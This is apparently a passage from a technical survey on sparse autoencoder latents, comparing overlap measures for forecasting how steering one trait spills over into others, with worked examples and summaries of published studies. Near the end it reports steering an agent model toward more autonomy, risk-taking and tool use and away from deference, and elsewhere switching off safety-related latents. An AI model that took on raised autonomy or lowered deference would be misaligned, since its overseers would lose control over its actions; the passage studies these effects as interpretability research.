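Humour and disdain share two latents out of four, sarcasm and friendliness, so their Jaccard index is 0.5. Their dot product is 4 − 4 + 0 + 0 = 0, so their cosine is also 0. Humour and mockery share only sarcasm, so their Jaccard index is 0.25. Their dot product is 4 and their lengths are 3 and √8, so their cosine is 4/(3 × 2.83) = 0.47. Humour is therefore closer to disdain by the Jaccard index but closer to mockery by the cosine.

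The cosine of humour and disdain is 0 because the sarcasm term (+4) and the friendliness term (−4) cancel. The separate terms suggest that steering toward humour might well affect disdain, but they don't show whether disdain will rise or fall, because that depends on which latent matters more to a judge of disdain.

Suppose steering tests settle the question. One unit of sarcasm raises the disdain score by 1, one unit of contempt raises it by 0.5, and the other two latents have no effect, so g_B = (1, 0, 0, 0.5). For humour, friendliness and wordplay each raise the score by 1, so g_A = (0, 1, 1, 0). The humorous sample texts contained a lot of sarcasm, but the judge doesn't find sarcasm funny by itself. The effect-weighted scores are

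humour → disdain: 2×1 + 2×0 + 1×0 + 0×0.5 = 2

disdain → humour: 2×0 + (−2)×1 + 0×1 + 1×0 = −2

Steering toward humour makes the model more disdainful, but steering toward disdain makes it less funny. Ong and colleagues measured similar opposite-signed pairs in real models. The cosine between humour and disdain predicts no effect in either direction, while their Jaccard index of 0.5 suggests a sizeable effect but not whether it is positive or negative. Steering toward mockery raises disdain by 2×1 + 2×0.5 = 3 and leaves humour unchanged, even though mockery and humour have a cosine of 0.47.

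### Weighting latents by their effect

The effect-weighted overlap combines the coefficients, which describe how an edit changes the latents, with the effects, which describe how the latents change the target trait. Like the probes of Ong and colleagues, the score needs no trait vector for the target.

Their propagation-map forecast, ⟨W v_A, r_B⟩, has the same structure. Replacing v_A with its latents gives

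⟨W v_A, r_B⟩ = Σ a_i ⟨W d_i, r_B⟩ + ⟨W e_A, r_B⟩

The term ⟨W d_i, r_B⟩ estimates g_i without steering. Summing over all the latents and adding the remainder gives exactly the original forecast, so splitting the vector into latents can improve a linear forecast like this one only by leaving some parts out. A larger gain would require better values of g_i, which means steering with the latents and scoring what the model writes.

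Those measurements take a lot of work, but an experimenter can reuse them. A judge can score the same steered answers for every target trait. Because the effects belong to the latents and not to a particular edit, a later edit at the same layer needs only its own coefficients. Many studies of misalignment use a less laborious version, keeping only the latents that pass a steering test. This amounts to setting every g_i to 1 or 0, which loses the difference between latents with different effects, such as one that encourages crime and one that causes factual errors.

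Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, avoid steering altogether by using activation in place of effect. They want to know how fine-tuning on one subject will change a model's performance on others. They put a few worked examples from the training set in the prompt and list the 100 latents that change most. Then they run questions from another subject through the model and add up the average activations of those 100 latents:

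score = Σ_{i∈D} h̄_i

D is the set of 100 latents and h̄_i is the average activation of latent i on the other subject's questions. The score depends on which trait is the source and which is the target, as a directional forecast should. However, it can't be negative, so it predicts the size of a change but not its sign. A latent's activation is also an imperfect substitute for its effect, given the difference between input and output latents.

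Adding up effects assumes that latents don't interact. When Feng and colleagues combined trait vectors, the effects did add up, but some of the latents in BLOCK-EM had little effect unless restrained as part of a group. An experimenter could check for interactions by steering with a few combinations of latents and comparing the results with the sums of their separate effects.

### Where to end the list

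Most latents on a signed list have tiny coefficients, so counting them requires a cut-off. If the lists in the worked example include only latents with coefficients of at least 1.5 in absolute value, wordplay drops off humour's list and contempt drops off disdain's. The two lists then contain the same latents, so their Jaccard index rises from 0.5 to 1, while their cosine stays at 0. For humour and mockery, the Jaccard index rises from 0.25 to 0.33, and the cosine only from 0.47 to 0.5. Weighted scores are less sensitive to the cut-off because the latents near it contribute little.

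A fixed list length can also be too long for some traits and too short for others. If a trait depends on 30 latents, a list of 200 contains 170 that hardly matter, and if it depends on 1,000, the same list omits most of them. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, the 100 latents that changed most accounted for only 25% of the total change. An alternative is to keep enough latents to cover a fixed share of the vector's squared length, such as 80%. The lists then differ in length, so containment and the Jaccard index can rank pairs of traits differently.

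The best number of latents to list for each trait may differ between steering and forecasting. *Steering Without Breaking* uses 20 per attribute because lower-ranked latents increasingly encode related attributes too, such as sentiment latents that shift formality. Leaving them out makes steering cleaner. But an ordinary trait vector includes these latents, and they matter most for forecasting the spillover from such an edit. Lengthening the lists from 20 to 50 raised the average number of shared latents from 1.1 to 3.4, and the maximum from 5 to 14.

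The rule for ranking the latents seems to matter less. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranked latents in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct by three measures of how well they distinguish reasoning from other text, and the three top-100 lists overlapped substantially. But in all three lists, the vast majority of the latents responded to particular tokens or short phrases that are common in reasoning. Two traits could share latents of this kind just because their sample texts use similar wording.

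The lists can also change when the meaning barely does. Bolik and colleagues compared the latents active on a noun with those active on the same noun after one or more adjectives. Adding adjectives switched off some of the noun's latents, although a yellow shovel is still a shovel and should in principle keep them all. This is unavoidable in a TopK SAE, where each new latent displaces another. Two edits that each activate strong new latents could therefore displace the same weaker ones, which would then appear on both lists with a minus sign. Averaging over many texts should reduce these accidental overlaps, and computing the lists separately from two halves of the texts would show how many remain.

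### Overlap by chance

Two lists will share some latents by accident. If every latent in a dictionary of size N is equally likely to be on a list, the expected number in common is

E[s] = n_A n_B / N

Two random lists of 200 latents from a dictionary of 131,072 share 200 × 200/131,072, or about 0.3, on average. Fewer than 1 in 200 pairs of lists share three or more. With a dictionary of 16,384, the average is 2.4, so sharing three would be unremarkable. Almost any real overlap looks large compared with chance. For example, the lists of 20 in the diffusion models shared 1.1 latents on average, more than 30 times the number expected by chance.

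This standard is far too easy to meet, because some latents are more likely than others to appear on a list. If latent i appears on any given list with probability p_i, and the lists are otherwise unrelated, the expected overlap is Σ p_i². Suppose 100 latents each have a 50% chance of appearing on any given list of 200, and the other latents share the remaining places equally. The 100 common latents alone produce an expected 100 × 0.25 = 25 matches, compared with 0.3 under the simple formula. Finding 25 shared latents would then be no evidence that the two traits are related.

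Dense latents are obvious candidates for these common entries. Sun and colleagues' figures for one layer of Gemma 2 2B imply roughly a hundred of them. Some track a token's position in the text, some its part of speech, and some the model's uncertainty about the next token. Subtraction removes a dense latent if it is equally active in both sets of texts. But if two edits both make replies longer, latents that track position could appear on both lists.

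Unrelated subjects also overlap in measured activations. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) listed the units with the highest average activation for each of 14 concepts in one dataset. In the base model, nearly 9% of these units were on all 14 lists. SAEs reduced the overlap but did not eliminate it. Lists based on differences in activation, rather than plain averages, should contain fewer latents shared by all the concepts.

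Measuring the background overlap with harmless contrasts is better than deleting every dense latent. Sun and colleagues argue that many dense latents represent something the model really uses, and an edit may have side effects through them. Comparing each trait's list with lists from harmless contrasts, made with the same cut-off, gives a distribution of background overlaps. The score for two traits counts as evidence only if it lies well above that distribution.

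Cosines need the same correction. In an early version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 24 traits and measured how each edit shifted the activations on neutral prompts. All 276 cosines between the 24 shifts were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84, even for traits with opposite behaviour. A component common to all the edits made up about half of each shift's length, which alone would give a cosine of around 0.27. Even after the researchers removed this component, the shifts for traits that their behavioural analysis placed at opposite ends were no more opposed than those for random pairs.

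## How the choice of autoencoder changes which latents are shared

Every overlap score so far uses lists of latents from the same trained SAE for both traits. Another SAE for the same layer can divide the same activations differently, so two traits might share eight latents in one SAE and two in another. The cosine between the traits' vectors would stay the same, because it doesn't involve an SAE.

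### Changing only the random seed

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine between partners, once using the encoder's rows and once the decoder directions. They counted a latent as having a counterpart only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

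On the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of 32,768 latents had a counterpart in the other SAE, compared with 30% of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Some unmatched latents were still interpretable. For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored well on the usual test, but its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. Even when nine SAEs were compared, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

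Latent numbers from one SAE are meaningless in another, so both traits would need new lists from the new dictionary, and the count of shared latents could easily change. These figures don't mean that a count of ten would fall to three, though, because the new lists might share other latents.

Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs trained from different seeds shared a smaller fraction of their latents than ReLU SAEs of the same sparsity, and that this fraction fell as the dictionary or k grew. They also learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. Agreement between Gemma Scope SAEs is therefore weak evidence that a result would hold after retraining from a different seed.

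### Same region, different axes

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often individual latents reappear across 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. A latent counted as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. About half the latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the others), and 8 to 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). Agreement is higher than on Llama, probably in part because the model and dictionary are smaller and the test uses only decoder directions.

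Unstable latents matter less to the model than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable latents, then sets of unstable ones four times as large, because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much less. "Substring" also appears in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32% respectively. A typical unstable latent responds to words that start with "Tor", and one stable latent responds to descriptions of characters in stories or films. Persona latents may therefore be among the more stable ones, though the study did not examine them separately.

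The type of SAE made a large difference at similar levels of sparsity:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of k. In this table, the more stable types explain less of the activation, so a researcher who wants a repeatable count may have to accept a less accurate reconstruction. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Larger dictionaries had mixed effects. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents cut the unstable share from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7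 of Pythia 160M.

Unstable latents rarely reappear individually, but they fall in much the same region of activation space each time. The region spanned by one SAE's unstable latents fits another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as its own. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 80 spread through the whole space and 20 in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. They also found the same plane, but they divided it differently, and latents in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

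This kind of disagreement can erase the very overlap that makes latents attractive. Take humour and disdain from the earlier worked example, leaving aside wordplay and contempt. Suppose a second SAE covers the sarcasm–friendliness plane with two axes halfway between the original ones:

| Trait | First SAE: sarcasm | First SAE: friendliness | Second SAE: (sarcasm + friendliness)/√2 | Second SAE: (sarcasm − friendliness)/√2 |
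|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 |
| Disdain | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2.83 |

Sarcasm and friendliness share two latents in the first SAE and none in the second, though their cosine is zero in both. If the two traits usually occur separately in text, the sparsity rule should favor the first pair of axes, which describes most texts with fewer latents. Where the text doesn't determine the choice of axes, the "hidden" overlap depends on the seed.

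*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when a latent has a match in another SAE, the match is the same latent rather than a direction that happens to lie nearby. In SAEs for Pythia 70M, matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. The share of latents with a match in both of the other SAEs fell from 64% at k = 64 to 3.4% at k = 256, where most latents were never active.

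Lim and colleagues also used measurements on a single SAE to predict which latents would reappear. Their predictor ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time. The most useful measurement was a latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Lim and colleagues were surprised to find that latents in crowded areas were more stable than isolated ones. A researcher with one public SAE could use such a predictor to give doubtful latents less weight, but someone would first have to train several SAEs to fit it. The predictor has also been tested only on small models in their study.

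### Splitting one latent into many

Changing the size of the dictionary can also change the overlap. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe an example from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. An SAE with about a million latents had one latent for San Francisco, an SAE with four million had two, and an SAE with 34 million had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

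Splitting can remove a shared latent even though the traits themselves stay the same. Suppose a small dictionary has one sarcasm latent with the direction (1, 0). A larger one replaces it with playful sarcasm, (0.96, 0.28), and contemptuous sarcasm, (0.96, −0.28). Let the humour vector be exactly the playful direction and the disdain vector exactly the contemptuous one. The cosine then breaks down as follows, using the earlier division into shared latents, cross terms and remainder:

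| Dictionary | Latents in common | From shared latents | From cross terms | From remainders | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0.92 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.84 |
| Large | 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |

The Jaccard index falls from 1 to 0, but splitting a latent can also raise the index. If two traits have ten latents each and share one, their index is 1/19, or 0.05. If the shared latent splits into eleven and both traits involve all eleven, the index becomes 11/29, or 0.38.

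A small dictionary can merge separate concepts into one latent, so two traits could share a latent even if they involve different concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls this merging *feature hedging* and finds that it gets stronger as the dictionary gets narrower.

It is unclear whether there is a right size in between. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares composite latents to molecules and predicts that larger SAEs with suitable sparsity will split them into their atoms. If so, counts should eventually settle. In a toy problem with a known number of meaningful features, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that the number of latents levelled off under a strong enough sparsity penalty but kept growing under a weak one. Leask (2025) is more doubtful in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Leask trained a second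 SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that many latents in large dictionaries are combinations of latents from smaller ones. Leask suggests choosing the size that suits the task. For spillover, that would mean trying several sizes on trait pairs with measured effects, then testing the chosen size on other pairs.

### Latents with holes in them

In feature absorption, a general latent remains but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in Gemma 2 2B that responds to words starting with S, but not to "short". Another latent responds to "short" and its variants, and its decoder direction includes a small component for the initial S. This latent activates about five times as strongly as the general one, so it adds about as much of that component as the general latent would have.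 When Chanin and colleagues removed the component, the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

The sparsity rule encourages this arrangement. The word "short" always starts with S, so the SAE can store both facts in one latent and activate one latent instead of two without losing accuracy. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They doubt that changing the size or sparsity will solve the problem. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for absorption. Training favors mutually exclusive latents over a broad latent that is active alongside narrower ones.

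Personality traits may well form such hierarchies. For example, a latent for comic villains might absorb a more general latent for toxic speech, so that only the narrower one fires on comic villains. If trait A's texts feature comic villains and trait B's feature other toxic speakers, the two traits' lists would share no latent, even though both edits would add toxicity.

Absorption can also give the overlap between two traits the wrong sign. Suppose the texts for trait A have comic villains on one side and ordinary toxic speakers on the other, and both sides are equally toxic. Subtracting the second side's latents from the first's gives the villain latent a positive sign and the toxic latent a negative one. If trait B raises the toxic latent, the signed overlap wrongly predicts that editing A will lower B. Comparing decoder directions would prevent this error, because the toxicity in the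 villain latent's direction cancels the negative contribution of the toxic latent.

### Five coffee latents in one dictionary

Even within one SAE, it can be hard to decide what counts as the same latent. In a 32,000-latent SAE for layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, Ronge and colleagues found five latents whose labels mention coffee. The labels refer to coffee in general, coffee-related experiences, cafés, the cultural significance of coffee, and drinks such as wine and coffee.

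The researchers chose ten terms to fit each label, such as "WiFi" for cafés and "Pinot Noir" for drinks, and measured all five latents on all the terms. If the labels were accurate, each latent should respond most strongly to its own terms. After adjusting for the latents' different scales, the matching latent was the most active for only two of the five sets of terms. The drinks latent mainly responded to whatever followed "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", and did not respond to "coffee" on its own.

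Two coffee-related edits could therefore share five latents or none, depending on which latents their sample texts activate. The same problem arises for personality traits, as with the sarcasm latents in GPT-4o. It may be worst for the most dominant latents. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the most dominant quarter scored slightly lower than the rest on a test of whether each latent represents a single concept (61.8% against 64.1%).

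### Different latents with similar directions

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, compared a score based on latent numbers with one based on decoder directions. They wanted to know whether making a model safer in one language would stop it from answering in that language. For eight languages and every layer of three models, they listed the five latents that best indicated a harmful answer, five for a harmless answer and five for the language of the prompt. They then computed the Jaccard index of pairs of lists, along with what they call the decoder cosine:

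DecCos(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σ_{i∈A} max_{j∈B} cos(d_i, d_j)

This measure takes the cosine between each latent in list A and the closest latent in list B, then averages the results. A shared latent contributes 1, and a different latent with a similar direction contributes almost as much. The average does not weight latents by how strongly each trait involves them, so it is not the cosine between the two trait vectors.

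The Jaccard index and decoder cosine often disagreed. For Hindi in the late layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the harm and language latents had a Jaccard index of 0.09 and a decoder cosine of 0.57. An index of 0.09 means that fewer than one in five latents were shared on average. Shared latents therefore account for less than 0.2 of the 0.57, and most of the similarity was between different latents. In the late layers of Gemma-2-9B-IT, six of the eight languages had a Jaccard index of zero, with decoder cosines of about 0.08 to 0.13. These cosines are small, but random directions would give only about 0.02.

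Upadhyaya and Sikdar then switched off the five harm latents for Hindi during the first 100 tokens of each answer:

| Model | Decoder cosine of harm and language latents | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Highly fluent answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.518 | 27.2% | 8.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.541 | 50.9% | 19.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 0.041 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 95.4% |

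Llama and Qwen wrote much less of their answers in Hindi, while Gemma kept answering in Hindi. In trait-editing terms, this loss of Hindi is spillover from a safety edit. The decoder cosine correctly separated Gemma from the other two models.

A second experiment concerned Vietnamese prompts. The researchers removed the Vietnamese latents for harmless answers and replaced those for harmful answers with their Chinese equivalents, all at layer 19. The scores here compare the Vietnamese and Chinese latents:

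| Model | Jaccard index | Decoder cosine | Fall in share of lines in Vietnamese | Highly fluent answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.4 points | 98% |
| Gemma | 0.111 | 0.223 | 5.1 points | 90% |
| Qwen | 0.428 | 0.809 | 61.3 points | 64% |

The decoder cosine and the Jaccard index both rank the models correctly, so this experiment can't show which is the better predictor. Some of the difference in overlap may also come from the SAEs rather than the models. Llama's SAE has 32,768 latents, Qwen's has about 115,000 and Gemma's has 16,384. Gemma's also uses JumpReLU, while the other two use a variant of TopK.

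Upadhyaya and Sikdar repeated the swap within Qwen, which avoids that problem, using safety latents nearly at right angles to the language latents. The share of Vietnamese then changed by only about one point, though harmful answers fell by 12% in relative terms instead of 20%. This is decent evidence that the direction of an edit affects its spillover. It doesn't show that directions predict spillover better than counts do, because the new Chinese latents also had to differ from the Vietnamese harm latents.

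### Merging, grouping and averaging

One fix is to treat latents with similar directions as the same latent. Gerasimov and colleagues do this when they combine several SAEs, dropping any latent whose cosine similarity to one they have already kept is 0.7 or more. In the splitting example, playful and contemptuous sarcasm have a cosine of 0.84, so merging them would restore the shared latent. But many related latents may not be that similar, since Lim and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates within a dictionary. A lower threshold would merge more split latents, but also more latents with different effects.

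Partial credit avoids the threshold. Instead of counting only identical latents, the score can include every pair, weighted by the cosine between their directions:

Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (d_i · d_j)

Partial credit handles splitting, absorption and rotated axes correctly. The resulting score is the dot product of the two trait vectors as rebuilt from their latents. Dividing it by the lengths of the rebuilt vectors gives their cosine, which differs from the cosine of the original vectors only because of what the dictionary leaves out. Partial credit therefore makes the score less dependent on the SAE by bringing it back toward the original cosine, the measure it was meant to improve on. Merging near-duplicate latents has the same effect to a lesser extent.

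Comparing subspaces can detect overlap that cosine similarity misses. Humour and disdain have a cosine of zero, but each has 8/9 of its squared length in the sarcasm–friendliness plane, whichever axes an SAE uses for that plane. A score based on how much of each trait vector lies in the same small subspace would therefore show a large overlap. The subspaces have to come from groups of latents that recur across SAEs, because any two vectors lie in some common plane. They also have to be small, because almost any two traits would overlap in a subspace as large as the one occupied by GPT-2's unstable latents, which is effectively 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions. Like a plain count of shared latents, this score doesn't indicate whether the target trait will rise or fall.

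Averaging the counts over seeds doesn't recover cosine similarity either. In the rotated example, humour and disdain share two latents in one SAE and none in the other. The average is one, but the gap shows that the individual counts are not very reliable. Averaging over dictionary sizes takes more care, because larger dictionaries can produce larger counts. Ranking the trait pairs within each dictionary and averaging the ranks would avoid this problem.

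Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Gerasimov and colleagues tried building one reliable dictionary instead. They pooled latents from several SAEs, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents, though some latents became less reproducible during the extra training.

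The effect-weighted overlap may need the least adjustment when the SAE changes. In the worked example, one unit of sarcasm raises disdain by 1 and friendliness has no effect on it, so one unit along the rotated axis (sarcasm + friendliness)/√2 should raise disdain by 0.71. Humour has a coefficient of 2.83 on that axis, so the forecast is 2.83 × 0.71 ≈ 2, the same as in the first SAE. The reverse forecast is still −2. When effects add in this way, every dictionary that reconstructs the source vector equally well gives the same forecast, which is not the cosine. However, each new dictionary needs its own steering tests.

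## Latent-based forecasts compared with measured side effects

Calculating effect-weighted overlap requires knowing how each latent affects a model's output, and testing latents one by one is slow. Several groups have tried to forecast these effects, or to use latents to forecast changes in traits, values or exam results. None set out to predict spillover from shared latents, but their results are the closest available evidence.

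### Mapping steering vectors to the latents they change

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured how a steering vector changes the text a model writes. They used Gemma-2-2B, a base model without chat training, and an SAE with 16,384 latents for layer 12. For each vector, they had the steered model write 896 continuations of a short prompt, each 32 tokens long. They ran the finished texts back through the model, averaged each latent's activation and subtracted the average for unsteered text:

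y = z̄(steered text) − z̄(unsteered text)

The vector y lists the latents that change in the output. These can be quite different from the latent used for steering. For example, one latent is active on a month name that follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write years, so the latents that rose were mostly for digits. Steering with a latent for the word "say" raised a latent for "hello". An overlap score compares what two trait vectors contain, so it would miss effects like these.

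Chalnev and colleagues then trained a linear map to predict y for any steering vector x:

ŷ = xM + b

The matrix M has one column per latent, and b is a constant. The training data came from 50,000 steering vectors, all decoder directions from a larger SAE for the same layer. The researchers scaled each vector so that all of them raised the model's prediction error by the same amount. Once the map is fitted, a forecast for a new vector takes a single matrix multiplication.

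One could forecast trait spillover by putting the source trait's vector through this map, then taking the dot product of the result with the target trait's signed list of latents. The forecast could be negative, and it could change if the source and target traits were swapped. Chalnev and colleagues did not try this, and they do not report the map's accuracy on vectors outside its training data.

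The evidence that the map works comes from using it to design steering vectors. The vector for raising latent j was the column M_j, scaled to length one, minus a correction for the constant b. A judge model scored the steered text for coherence and for staying on one of nine topics, such as weddings or anger. The product of the two scores averaged 0.36 for these vectors, 0.22 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.13 for the latent's own decoder direction. On Gemma-2-9B the averages were 0.34, 0.25 and 0.22, though difference-of-means vectors scored higher on four of the nine topics.

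The map is better than a decoder direction at finding what raises a chosen latent, but its forecasts for the other latents look less trustworthy. When the researchers used the whole map to solve for a vector with exactly the desired effects, the average score fell to 0.12. The drop may be partly numerical, because solving for a vector this way magnifies small errors in M.

The constant b resembles drift, the tendency of some traits to move under almost any edit. Its largest entries are mostly for latents that are active on a large share of tokens. For both the month latent and the "say" latent, the biggest change was in latent 6810, which is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning. A forecast scored on every latent could do well just by predicting that these frequently active latents will move.

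In an informal exercise with an earlier Gemma model, Chalnev and colleagues also searched for wedding-related latents by similarity of decoder direction and by similarity of effect. Both searches found latents for marriage, wives and husbands. Only the search by effect found 11 others, including latents for ceremonies, venues and in-laws, while only the search by direction found latents for parents and siblings. The researchers chose by eye which latents belonged, so the counts are weak evidence. Still, latents with similar effects may have quite different directions, so a count of shared latents and a cosine would both miss the connection.

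### Forecasting how cleanly a latent steers

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether properties of a latent can show in advance how messy its effects will be. Duan took 300 latents in each of four models, added each latent's decoder direction to the last token of short Wikipedia passages, and recorded two kinds of outcome. Stability is how consistently the latent pushes the model's next-token scores in the same direction:

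S_k = (1/N) Σ_i cos(Δ_i, Δ̄)

Here Δ_i is the change in the scores on passage i, Δ̄ is the average change, and N is the number of passages. Collateral is the number of latents in a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05.

The predictors can be computed without steering the model. One is crowding, the average absolute cosine between a latent's decoder direction and those of its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Others measure how often the latent is active alongside other latents, and how strongly its direction would change the next-token scores if it were added directly at the model's output. Duan fitted a ridge regression to some of the latents and measured the rank correlation between forecast and outcome on the rest. The simplest baselines used only how often a latent is active, or only how strongly it activates. The table shows how much the full set of predictors,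 excluding activation strength, improved the correlation on average over eight outcomes.

| Model | Gain over frequency | Gain over activation strength | Best single predictor of a side effect | Its correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.390 | 0.249 | Crowding, for collateral | 0.466 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.421 | 0.299 | Direct effect on token scores, for collateral | 0.391 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.193 | 0.182 | Length of the encoder row, for stability | 0.350 |
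| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.451 | 0.386 | Direct effect on token scores, for collateral | 0.464 |

The gains look large partly because frequency is a very weak baseline. Its correlation with collateral was zero in GPT-2 and 0.02 in Llama, while the full set reached a respectable 0.56 and 0.63. Llama's average isn't quite comparable with the others, because its eight outcomes include the overall size of the effect, which was the easiest to forecast. Without that outcome, Llama's gain over frequency is about 0.41.

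The decoder directions in Llama's SAE also differ in length, and Duan added each one at its own length, so some latents got a bigger push than others. A latent with a longer direction should disturb more of the later latents for that reason alone. Dividing collateral by the size of the effect corrects for much of this, and the full set still reached 0.47, compared with 0.16 for frequency.

Duan then used the forecasts to choose latents. A regression trained on some of the 300 latents ranked the rest from cleanest to messiest, and Duan steered with the top and bottom groups on new passages. In GPT-2, the "clean" latents were more stable (0.61 against 0.54) and caused less collateral per unit of effect (3.5 against 4.0). In Pythia they were better only on stability. In Llama and Gemma they were better only on collateral, which was about a quarter lower in Llama and slightly lower in Gemma.

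To test how much the results depend on the dictionary, Duan repeated the Llama experiment with SAEs of 128,000 latents instead of 32,000, keeping the model, layers and passages the same. The average gain over frequency was 0.420, nearly as large as before, but the gain over activation strength fell from 0.386 to 0.266. Latents chosen because they were forecast to be clean still had lower collateral (0.25 against 0.29), but the difference was no longer statistically significant. A different set of predictors improved stability instead. Duan also counted the side effects in later latents from the wider dictionary, so the outcome measure changed along with the predictors.

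Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, looked for the smallest steering coefficient at which a latent raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, latents in more crowded parts of the dictionary tended to need smaller coefficients, with rank correlations of −0.55 and −0.27. In Qwen3-8B, crowding helped only to separate latents that worked from latents that didn't. The researchers' explanation is that steering along one decoder direction also partly steers along its neighbours, which often help produce the same behaviour.

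By the same reasoning, steering a crowded latent at a fixed strength should cause more side effects, as Duan found in GPT-2. Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work, so it isn't clear whether crowded latents still cause more of them when each latent is steered only as strongly as needed.

These studies forecast how much else will change when someone steers with a latent, not which traits will change. A developer therefore can't use crowding to predict whether more warmth will mean more flattery. The forecasts would be more useful for designing the edit, because the developer could leave out latents that tend to have many side effects. Duan's outcomes also concern a single next token in an encyclopedia passage, which is very different from a judge's rating of a whole reply.

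### Nearly orthogonal vectors with a common side effect

The closest experiment on traits is in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), which also reported the low cosines between agent traits mentioned earlier. The experiment used Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B as an agent that could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. The five traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference.

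For each trait, the experimenter fitted a probe to the SAE latents of contrasting prompts and turned its weights w into a steering vector:

v = W_dec w

The experimenter then steered the agent in 50 scenarios and compared its behaviour with that of the unsteered agent in the same scenarios. The results are in units of Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, where 0.8 or more conventionally counts as large:

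| Steering vector | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

The tool-use and risk vectors are the pair to compare because both come from the same SAE at layer 21. The cosine between their latent weights is −0.017. This cosine is the normalised signed weighted overlap, computed with probe weights instead of activation differences. Both edits made the agent score as more autonomous, with d = 0.68 for tool use and 1.29 for risk, although the cosine suggests that they have nothing in common. Two edits can evidently have the same large side effect without a positive overlap between their latents.

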